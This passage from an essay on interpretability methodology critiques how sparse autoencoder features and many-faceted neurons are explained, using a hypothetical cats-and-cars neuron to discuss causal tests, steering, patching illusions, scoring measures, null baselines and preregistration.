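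*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on tests of identifying a known concept with a single feature (0.69 versus 0.72) and using features to change one fact without affecting others (0.73 versus 0.72).

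This result is less damning than it sounds, because the restricted SAEs that came closest were only partly random. Their directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so a direction could still have a component of 0.6 along something learned in training. SAEs with fixed random directions did worse, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 at changing facts. But even they were far from useless, so a respectable score can't show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

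Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in a layer of 100 dimensions. The features varied widely in how often they occurred, as real ones do. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If one facet of a neuron is rare, an SAE may give it no feature, and the neuron will look simpler than it is.

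Finding a single feature behind all of a neuron's facets doesn't prove that they share one concept, because SAEs can also mix features, for example when the dictionary is too small to represent them separately. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked a published SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts and found a few directions that were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. But only seven concepts had a good match, so for most of the others the closest direction was probably just a poor match.

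### Comparing the pieces

An SAE will split both a real concept and an arbitrary mixture, so we can't learn much about a neuron by counting the pieces. The relationships between the pieces are more useful. In the cat example, the whole-tabby and whole-Siamese directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because both contain the cat direction. The similarity between two unrelated features in a large layer would usually be close to zero. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that the directions of related features, such as those for base64, formed tight clusters.

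For 4e:55, a researcher could train SAEs of several sizes on its layer, with several seeds for each size, and find the features that contribute most to the neuron's activation. If sleekness connects cats and cars, the cat-face and car-front features should be more similar than cat and car features usually are in that layer. They might also merge in a smaller SAE. If the cat-face feature instead merges with a dog-face feature, and the car-front feature with a lorry-front feature, the union account becomes more likely.

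The comparison has to leave out 4e:55. With entries of 0.5 and 0.4 on that neuron, sharing it would add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the two features' cosine similarity. Cat faces and car fronts seldom appear together, so co-occurrence couldn't easily explain a high similarity between the remaining entries. A high similarity would be a good reason to test the neuron on images of snakes.

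## Causal tests of explanations for neurons and SAE features

Someone who thinks sleekness unites the facets of neuron 4e:55 can test the idea by changing either the picture or the neuron's activation. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and steering adds to it or fixes it at a high value. Researchers can also replace it with the activation from another input, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit.

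Editing the input tests what makes a neuron fire, while changing its activation tests how the neuron affects later layers. An explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### What each explanation predicts

For 4e:55, the three explanations make these predictions:

| Change | Sleekness | A list: cat faces, cat legs, car fronts | Two bright round spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sports car boxy but keep its headlights | Activation falls | Activation stays high | Activation stays high |
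| Paint two bright spots on a bare wall | Little change | Little change | Activation rises |
| Turn the neuron up for a fluffy Persian cat | Scores rise for sleek things, such as Siamese cats | Scores rise for cats and cars, sleek or not | Scores rise for things with bright eyes or lamps |
| Turn the neuron off for a Siamese cat, then for a sports car | Both answers shift towards less sleek things | Cat scores fall for the cat, and car scores fall for the car | Both answers shift away from things with bright eyes or lamps |

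If a neuron represents a unifying concept, changing its activation should have the same kind of effect whichever facet is in the picture. If turning off 4e:55 made a Siamese cat look more like a Persian and a sports car look more like a jeep, that would be good evidence that the neuron represents sleekness, because a list of separate facets gives no reason to expect that pattern. These predictions are simplified, since later layers combine 4e:55 with many other neurons and might respond weakly to a change in just one.

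### Swapping patches between facets

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) edited images to test ten neurons in ResNet-50, chosen for their high scores on an index of polysemanticity. To calculate the index, they took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated a neuron, used the image model CLIP to turn each into an embedding, and sorted the embeddings into two to five clusters.

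The index multiplies three scores. The first measures how well the clusters separate, the second how closely they match the dataset's class labels, and the third how clearly each cluster fits one text description better than the next best. Gupta and Kumar compare each score with a null baseline, the score expected if there were no real structure. A score no better than the baseline becomes 0.5, and a score far above it approaches 1. A neuron at chance level on all three therefore gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

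A null baseline is useful because clustering methods will find clusters in almost anything. But Gupta and Kumar describe making their baseline for cluster separation by rotating all of a neuron's embeddings together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Any clusters would survive the rotation, so this baseline can't show how patches without clusters would score. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.42 with the original.

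The causal test replaced the image patch that most strongly activated the neuron. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it.

The drop for the other cluster is odd because both clusters came from the neuron's top 50 patches, so the union and unifying accounts both predict that either kind of patch will keep it firing strongly. Perhaps the new patch clashed with the rest of the picture, as a car's headlights would on a cat's body. The swaps are evidence that the patches' content matters, but they don't show whether the clusters share a concept. A better test would use a patch that fits the proposed concept but belongs to neither cluster.

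### Do SAE features encode reasoning?

The most thorough test of a broad explanation concerns reasoning in language models. Many models write out their steps before they answer. Several research groups had looked for SAE features that fire more on such text than on other text, and interpreted them as representing reasoning. This explanation is unifying because it covers text on subjects as different as algebra and databases. An obvious alternative is that the features respond to words that are common in written reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "let".

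Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the two explanations on six models, including Gemma 3 12B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

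d = (average for reasoning − average for ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes features with very different activation ranges comparable. If the activations followed bell curves with equal spread, a d of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning text activated the feature more than a random ordinary text 71% of the time. In each configuration (a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method), the researchers kept the top 100 features that passed their thresholds. The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, so they separated the two kinds of text.

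### Adding a few words

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and put a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, calculated d again, and classified each feature by the largest effect:

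| Effect of the added tokens | Class | Share of features in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 23% to 66% |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6% to 16% |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14% to 25% |
| Smaller or not significant | Context-dependent | 10% to 55% |

The study's main result is that 45% to 90% of features responded to the added tokens across 22 configurations, counting the first three classes together. That range fits the 14 main configurations, but the share in the other eight ranged from 43% to 96%. Results also depended heavily on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of features were token-driven.

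Taking the best of eight attempts inflates the results a little, but with 500 texts in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2. The small size of the effect is a bigger issue. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an altered text would activate the feature more than an unaltered one only 56% of the time.

In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the added tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few features with very high activations could account for most of the change in the average.

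For token-driven features, the shared-cue explanation led to a risky prediction that proved correct. A weak response is harder to interpret, because a feature that tracks reasoning might also respond a little to "wait", since the word can indicate that reasoning is under way. Comparing the altered texts with texts that contain three unrelated tokens would also help, because any odd insertion might disturb a feature.

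### Searching for counterexamples

For features that did not respond to added tokens, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They tested up to 20 such features per configuration. The procedure for each one was:

1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts that activate it, then proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that fit the proposed pattern but contain no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
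3. It paraphrases five reasoning texts, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation is below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeats the process for up to ten rounds, or until it has three false positives and three false negatives, and then classifies the feature.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any tested in the other configurations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired for a passage that worked out a length of time in stages, but also for instructions on ironing shirts that said to press the collars separately and spray the cuffs individually.

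A cue such as "separately" explains all three results. The false positive alone could also be explained by a broader concept, splitting a task into parts, which applies to ironing as well as arithmetic. But that concept predicts that the feature should also fire for a paraphrase that still added the minutes up to eleven o'clock to the hour after it, and the feature did not fire there.

Some other paraphrases are less convincing. One original text showed someone deciding which operation to use in a problem about stickers, while the paraphrase only stated that subtraction gives the answer. A feature for deliberation could reasonably fire on the original and not on the paraphrase. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so a mistaken idea of what counts as reasoning could affect both.

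Another worry is that almost any feature would fail if someone searched for long enough. A feature that responded correctly to 95% of paraphrases would still produce three or more false negatives over ten rounds 46% of the time. But where Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, about three quarters of features needed no more than two. Over two rounds, or ten paraphrases, a 95% reliable feature would produce three or more false negatives only about 1% of the time. The comparison is rough because Gemini was deliberately looking for weak points, but the failures don't look like rare exceptions. It would also help to know whether a feature whose broad meaning is already well established can pass the procedure.

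### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might find the word "wait" more easily than the reasoning around it. They write the model's activations on a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in every reasoning text, and a is its strength. The rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text, is b g, where g is a random mixture of k − 1 other directions with an average squared length of 1.

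Suppose an SAE has exactly the right k directions, all at right angles. The penalty on its activations, with strength λ, moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and removes those that are smaller than that. A cue with a large coefficient loses little. The varying part has its strength divided among many small coefficients, so it can lose nearly everything. The theorem gives an upper limit on the average squared length that survives:

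b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u.

For example, suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and there are 100 varying directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, so most fall below the cutoff of 0.2, and about 1.2% of their squared length remains. With 400 varying directions, less than 0.001% remains.

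The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts have in common. If a model also had one stable direction for "working through a problem", an SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". So the result explains why an SAE would miss reasoning that has no common direction, but it can't show that reasoning has none. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments.

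Sparsity doesn't prevent an SAE from finding sleekness if the network represents it with one direction. But if sleekness is spread over many directions that vary from object to object, the SAE will find a feature for headlights more easily than one for sleekness.

### Is the standard too strict?

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that uses the same phrases, and remain active when the wording of the reasoning changes. They acknowledge that this standard is strict. It excludes a feature that responds partly to wording and partly to reasoning, and it doesn't test whether many features represent reasoning together.

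I think the claim that a single feature "encodes reasoning" should meet the strict standard, because it implies all three conditions. A weaker claim needs less evidence. For example, these features can work well for finding passages written in a step-by-step style, as long as nobody changes the style to avoid detection.

The features may also be useful for changing what a model does. Earlier studies found that steering such features made models reason for longer. A feature could have this effect without representing reasoning, since making a model more likely to write "wait" could lead it to check its work.

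Ma and colleagues steered three features and understate the effects by describing them as minimal. Steering one feature cut Gemma 3 12B's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four choices would give 25%, so the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Amplifying the features this much clearly can affect performance. Steering random directions by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to these features.

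### Features that never fire

Removing an SAE feature can have no effect even when its direction matches a real concept. Bal demonstrated this with a toy network that stored 22 known features in eight neurons. He trained SAEs on the network and found the SAE direction closest to each known feature, counting it as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. If the matching SAE feature never fired when the known feature was present, he called the match causally inert, since removing a feature whose activation is already zero changes nothing.

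In a poor SAE, 17 of all 22 pairs (77%) were inert, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.9 threshold. The study's summary misdescribes this figure as up to 77% of successful matches. A later, more controlled run found that 3 of 18 matches were inert in a poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. In a published SAE for GPT-2, with a lower threshold of 0.5, 1 of 7 matches was inert. These samples are too small to estimate a general rate, but the toy network makes the cause clear.

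Known features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the good SAE learned one direction for both. The activation along that direction can't be negative, so it fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8, even though the direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997 with feature 8.

Ablating the SAE feature therefore had no effect on inputs that contained feature 8. But steering it in the negative direction raised the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

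If 4e:55's layer stored cats and cars this way, an SAE might have one feature that fired for cats and could produce cars when someone pushed it below zero. Finding both effects in one direction would not show that cats and cars share a concept. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the ablation result that the direction was unrelated to cars. Checking whether the feature fires at all is an easy way to avoid that mistake.

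### Waking a dormant pathway

Copying part of an activation from one input to another can also produce a convincing effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons' activations are x, 0 and x. The output is

0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3 = x

Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Only neuron 3 carries the input through the network.

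Now suppose we choose a direction that points equally along neurons 1 and 2. We run the network on an input of 1, but copy in the value along that direction from a run on an input of 5. Neuron 1 differs by 4 between the two runs, and copying along this direction adds half of that difference to each of the two neurons. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5 because the intervention activated a dormant pathway through neuron 2, even though neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2 normally carries the input to the output.

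Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the names to do this, and that one layer contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used an automated search to find a direction in that layer that changed the answer when they copied in its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

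| What they copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model ended up scoring the wrong name higher than the right one on average. In the layer, one direction had a much larger effect than all the activations together, which is a warning sign. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

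Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They agree that such cases will be common, but see them as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since their own searches on another task reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues think the loss of preference is a better measure, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer and no single part has to change it.

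Wu and colleagues also argue that the check would reject the correct direction in the three-neuron example. When they remove the disconnected part of neuron 3's direction, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But they use the shortened direction that remains, while the original test rescales it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. The diagonal direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example is therefore too small to show whether the check works.

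This effect matters for unifying explanations. Someone could search a layer for a "sleekness" direction that turns fluffy cats into sleek ones and boxy cars into sports cars. Finding one would show that the direction can produce those changes, but the network might never use it that way on ordinary pictures.

### Steering beyond the natural range

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found a similar gap with steering. It studied two published SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. One fires more for people, films, cities and songs that the model can recall facts about, and the other, the "unknown" feature, fires more for those it can't. A natural interpretation is that the model uses the "unknown" feature to determine when to respond that it can't answer.

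Steering seemed to confirm this. On 400 questions about unknown subjects, it raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, and the share rose for all four kinds of subject. A unifying explanation predicts this consistent effect across facets.

But steering had pushed the feature far above any activation it reached on its own. Che and Li then changed the feature only at the last token of the subject's name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the value steering had produced raised the share by 12 points. The model responds to the direction, but the feature's ordinary values seem to have little influence.

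The "known" feature failed a different test. The model answers more accurately when a question uses a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F", and common names also activate the feature more. Across 500 pairs of names, the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole state at the name's token from the common-name question to the rare-name one improved accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's activation lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the feature didn't carry the information that helped.

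A feature that correlates strongly with a behaviour may have little influence on it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma 2 9B complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they also prove that observations alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do, because an intervention can move the model along directions in which ordinary inputs don't vary.

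### Broad concepts that passed

Some broad concepts have passed causal tests. Che and Li tested a set of 147 SAE features that other researchers had linked to grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a small language model. To handle grammatical number correctly, the model has to prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li used nouns that had not been used to choose the features, and changed the features only to values taken from real sentences.

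They measured three effects as fractions of the normal difference in behaviour, so 1 means the whole difference. Installing copies the features' values from an input that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and removing does the reverse. Restoring disrupts an earlier part of the model, puts the features' normal values back, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns. They also tested directions for unknown subjects that they had made without an SAE, by comparing average activations:

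| What they changed | Installing | Removing | Restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "Unknown" feature in Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| "Known" feature in Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| "Unknown" direction in Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown" direction in Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The grammatical number features did well on all three tests. The results for the "known" and "unknown" features were small enough to be due to chance. The Llama direction could produce nearly the whole behaviour, but removing it made little difference, perhaps because the model had the same information elsewhere. A weak ablation result is therefore not enough to reject an explanation.

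Che and Li also tested a direction for refusing harmful requests. Setting it to its average value for refused requests raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Removing it at one token lowered them by 6 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. This direction did not come from an SAE, but it shows that a broad concept can have a large effect without being set to an extreme value.

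The evidence for grammatical number is strong but has limits. The scores depended on how Che and Li wrote the new values into the model. Another method that matched the requested feature values more closely reduced the installing score to 0.80 and the restoring score to 0.56. The features may also be responding to the final "s" that most English plurals share, and irregular plurals such as "children" and "mice" are the best test of that. The scores are for all 147 features together, so they don't show that any one feature represents grammatical number by itself.

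## Standards for accepting a unifying explanation

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for curve detectors, which together are still one of the fullest cases for what a neuron does. Some of the arguments are better than others at exposing a false unifying explanation. The table applies each to the idea that 4e:55 detects sleekness.

| Argument | Result for curve detectors | Could it expose a false sleekness explanation? |
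|---|---|---|
| Optimized pictures | Reliably curves | Partly, since whiskers and fur are odd things for a sleekness detector to produce |
| Dataset examples | Strong firing for curves at the expected angle, weaker firing for imperfect ones | Only if some of the pictures that fire the neuron aren't sleek |
| Artificial images | Little response to straight lines or sharp corners | Yes, with sleek shapes that are neither cats nor cars |
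| Rotation | As one detector stops firing, the next one starts | Yes, if researchers change sleekness by degrees instead of angle |
| Incoming weights | A readable method for detecting curves | Partly, because separate cat and car pathways could still serve one concept |
| Later use | Units for circles and spirals use the output | Yes, if later units treat it as evidence of cats and cars, sleek or not |
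| Rebuilding by hand | Hand-set weights largely reproduce the detectors | Yes, but only if someone can turn "sleek" into weights |

On their own, optimized images and dataset examples mostly illustrate a broad explanation rather than test it. They show what makes the neuron fire, and a motivated viewer can find something sleek in most of them. The artificial images were a better test because Olah and colleagues knew what should not activate a curve detector.

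For more complex units, such as the dog-head detector, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" considers optimized pictures and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument". That is reasonable for a narrow label like "dog heads", because if the neuron also responded to something else, it would probably show up among the examples. The same evidence is weaker when the label is broad enough to fit whatever examples appear.

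Olah and colleagues also admit that all seven arguments together can't rule out a rare second cause of firing. Sampling can limit how common such a cause could plausibly be. If it accounted for 1% of the pictures that fire a neuron, a random sample of 300 of those pictures would miss it only about 5% of the time.

### Claims that could turn out wrong

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that looking at pictures can work like a Rorschach test, reinforcing what the researcher already believes. They recommend stating hypotheses that a result could contradict, and they refine an example in stages. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, cannot be refuted because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The final version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on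 round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, and specifies the result that would favour it.

"4e:55 captures the sleekness of cats and cars" is at the first stage. "Some other sleek things fire 4e:55" is testable but weak, because a single example, such as an eel, would confirm it. A stronger version is that, among animals other than cats, the neuron's activation rises with people's ratings of their sleekness. The list account predicts no such rise.

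Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, since two models can give the same answers, one for good reasons and the other for bad ones. This use depends on getting the explanation right, and it would require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

An imaginary translation model has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron's firing equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is choosing gender by profession, which may be a harmful bias. If it detects men, the model is following Spanish grammar. More examples from the same data can't show which one the neuron detects,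 but testing it on a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could.

### Checking the score itself

Even a clear prediction must be tested with a measure that can detect failure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In their example, a neuron is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires only for the pets. Recall, the share of pictures the neuron fires for that fit the label, is perfect for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of pictures fitting the label that make the neuron fire, is perfect for "pet" but also for "dog", which is too narrow.

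A good measure should pass two sanity checks, each of which alters a correct label and tests whether its score falls. One check makes the label too narrow by randomly deleting half of its positive cases, and the other makes it too broad by adding as many false cases as there are true ones. Only five measures passed both: F1, intersection over union (IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds.

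Unifying explanations are more likely to be too broad than too narrow. Suppose that neuron 4e:55 fires for 100 of 10,000 pictures, that all 100 are sleek, and that 900 other pictures are sleek too. The label "sleek" then has a recall of 1. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on pictures that make the neuron fire and on pictures that don't, is 0.95. But its IoU is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18, so a poor label can score very well on recall and balanced accuracy.

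The choice of examples also matters. When Oikarinen and colleagues made the label too broad, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% when half the examples were top-activating, as in the method OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. If all the cats and cars in a dataset are sleek and nothing else is, "sleek things" and "cats and cars" get the same score on every measure.

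### What would nonsense have scored?

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because standard analyses didn't correct for the number of comparisons, they found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a null model, one known to lack the mechanism in question, and reporting both results.

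A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. In harder cases, a result is well above chance but no better than what a random network produces. Leavitt and Morcos describe such a case from research on heat maps that highlight the important parts of a picture. Many methods produced nearly the same map after researchers randomized the network, and a simple edge detector produced similar maps.

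A mock neuron whose activation is the larger of two unrelated neurons' activations is a better null for 4e:55 than random weights. Random weights would only test whether the network learned something about cats and cars, which nobody doubts. The mock neuron is a union by construction, and researchers can calculate its response to any picture. People who don't know which neurons are real could write a unifying explanation for 4e:55 and for each of 20 mock neurons, then test all 21 explanations on new pictures. If the explanation for 4e:55 scores highest, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

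*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that explanation scores can mislead when there is no baseline for comparison. It examined SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores explanations and their scores. In one common test, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The site had cut most of the activating passages so that the most strongly activating token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

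Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule scored 0.880 under a more cautious assumption. The language models rarely gave the same answer as the rule in the few cases where the rule was wrong, so they probably weren't using the shortcut. But a score of 0.838 means little until someone reports what a rule that ignores the explanation would score.

Chen also swapped explanations between features. On passages without the shortcut, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right explanation and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's. This control is too easy for a unifying explanation. "Sleek things" would outscore a random neuron's label just by predicting activations on cats and cars, so it should have to outscore the label "cats and cars".

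### When there are thousands of labels

Someone who tests many explanations will accept some false ones by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed explanations are right, and a test passes 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It will pass 80 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 36% of the accepted explanations will be false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits this share, called the false discovery rate, with decoys known as knockoffs. The study took 512 active SAE features from Pythia-70M and made a decoy for each. The decoys copy the correlations among the real features but carry no further information about the label. A classifier then used features and decoys together to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Each feature's score is

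Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its decoy|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are luck. The method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

It selected 129 features. For the ratio to stay within 0.1, no more than 11 features can have had equally strong negative scores.

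The guarantee covers the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10% of these 129 are false. It also depends on modeling the activations with a bell curve, which fits SAE features badly because they are often exactly zero. Some of the other 75% of features, which the study describes as noise or spurious correlations, could be real but irrelevant to film reviews, such as a feature for legal citations.

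Knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with sentiment, but they can't show that "positive sentiment" is the right description of it, just as a correlation with photographs of cats can't show that 4e:55 is a cat neuron. They are useful here for screening thousands of candidate features before anyone tries to explain them.

### Saying what has to be true

An experiment can work as planned and still not support the claim drawn from it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims should list the assumptions that connect the experiment to the claim, test the main ones or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusion would change if one failed.

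In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder examined ten well-known interpretability papers, including those by Bricken et al., Huang et al. and Makelov et al. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good score as if it established the cause. In the second audit, two coders judged that between 19 and 26 of 30 papers did the same, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't appear. The smaller audit is better evidence that papers lack these sections, although Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and don't offer it as an estimate for the field.

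Comparing fluffy cats with sleek ones isolates the effect of sleekness only if the cats differ in nothing else that affects the neuron, but long fur also changes the texture and hides the outline of the face. Photographs of the same cat before and after grooming would keep the face and eye colour constant, though not the texture. If the activation changed, researchers would still have to separate the effects of shape and texture before they could attribute the change to sleekness.

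### Blinding, held-out facets and written predictions

Interpretability researchers already use blinding. For instance, the raters in Bricken's and Bolukbasi's studies didn't know which kind of unit or set they were judging. When testing a unifying concept, the people who decide whether a picture fits it shouldn't know whether the picture activates the neuron. Otherwise, if the concept is sleekness, they might call a moderately fluffy cat sleek because they know it activates the neuron.

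Testing on held-out data is another common standard. Oikarinen and colleagues say the data used to test an explanation should be separate from the data used to write it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also calls for hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the positive cases but shouldn't activate the feature. Barez and colleagues suggest having people make predictions on new inputs and measuring how much better those who have read the explanation do than those who haven't.

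New images of cats and cars would meet the first requirement but would only weakly test the sleekness explanation. Holding out a whole facet is a stricter test. If someone had seen only the cat faces and car fronts and proposed that the neuron detects two bright spots, the cat legs would have counted against that explanation. Researchers could use a clustering method to hide one facet of a newly studied neuron, but this seems to be untried. It is too late to do this for 4e:55, because everyone interested already knows its facets.

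Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, design and analysis before running the experiment. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found in *Preregistering NLP research* that preregistration was increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed among natural language processing researchers. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues don't require it. In a trial described in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), several participants might have reported biased results if they hadn't had to follow their plan.

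A few interpretability researchers have set their predictions or decision rules in advance. Chen registered decision rules for several analyses, including a test of whether the shortcut changed how features ranked. The test did not show that it did. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, committed its predictions to version control before the data existed. It also listed results that would refute its claims. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical pass marks in advance and credits three of its most useful results to tests that clearly failed. None of these studies registered a prediction about what unites a many-faceted neuron.

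Some automated systems also require a definite hypothesis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) prompts the model to specify what a component computes, which inputs it works on and what it contributes later, and to explain why any earlier hypotheses failed. This is good practice as long as the new hypothesis is tested on new data, because an explanation revised to fit a failed test will pass that test.

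### A test for 4e:55

For 4e:55, a full protocol could look like this:

1. Write down both accounts. The sleekness account is that the neuron fires for anything with a smooth, streamlined shape and for nothing else. The list account is that it fires for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, sleek or not, and for nothing else.
2. Collect four groups of 50 photographs: sleek cats and cars; fluffy cats and boxy cars; other sleek things, such as snakes, ferrets and dolphins; and things that are neither sleek nor listed, such as hedgehogs and haystacks. People who don't know the purpose rate each one for sleekness, and only clear cases stay in.
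3. Define firing as an activation above half the median for a separate set of cat and car photographs.
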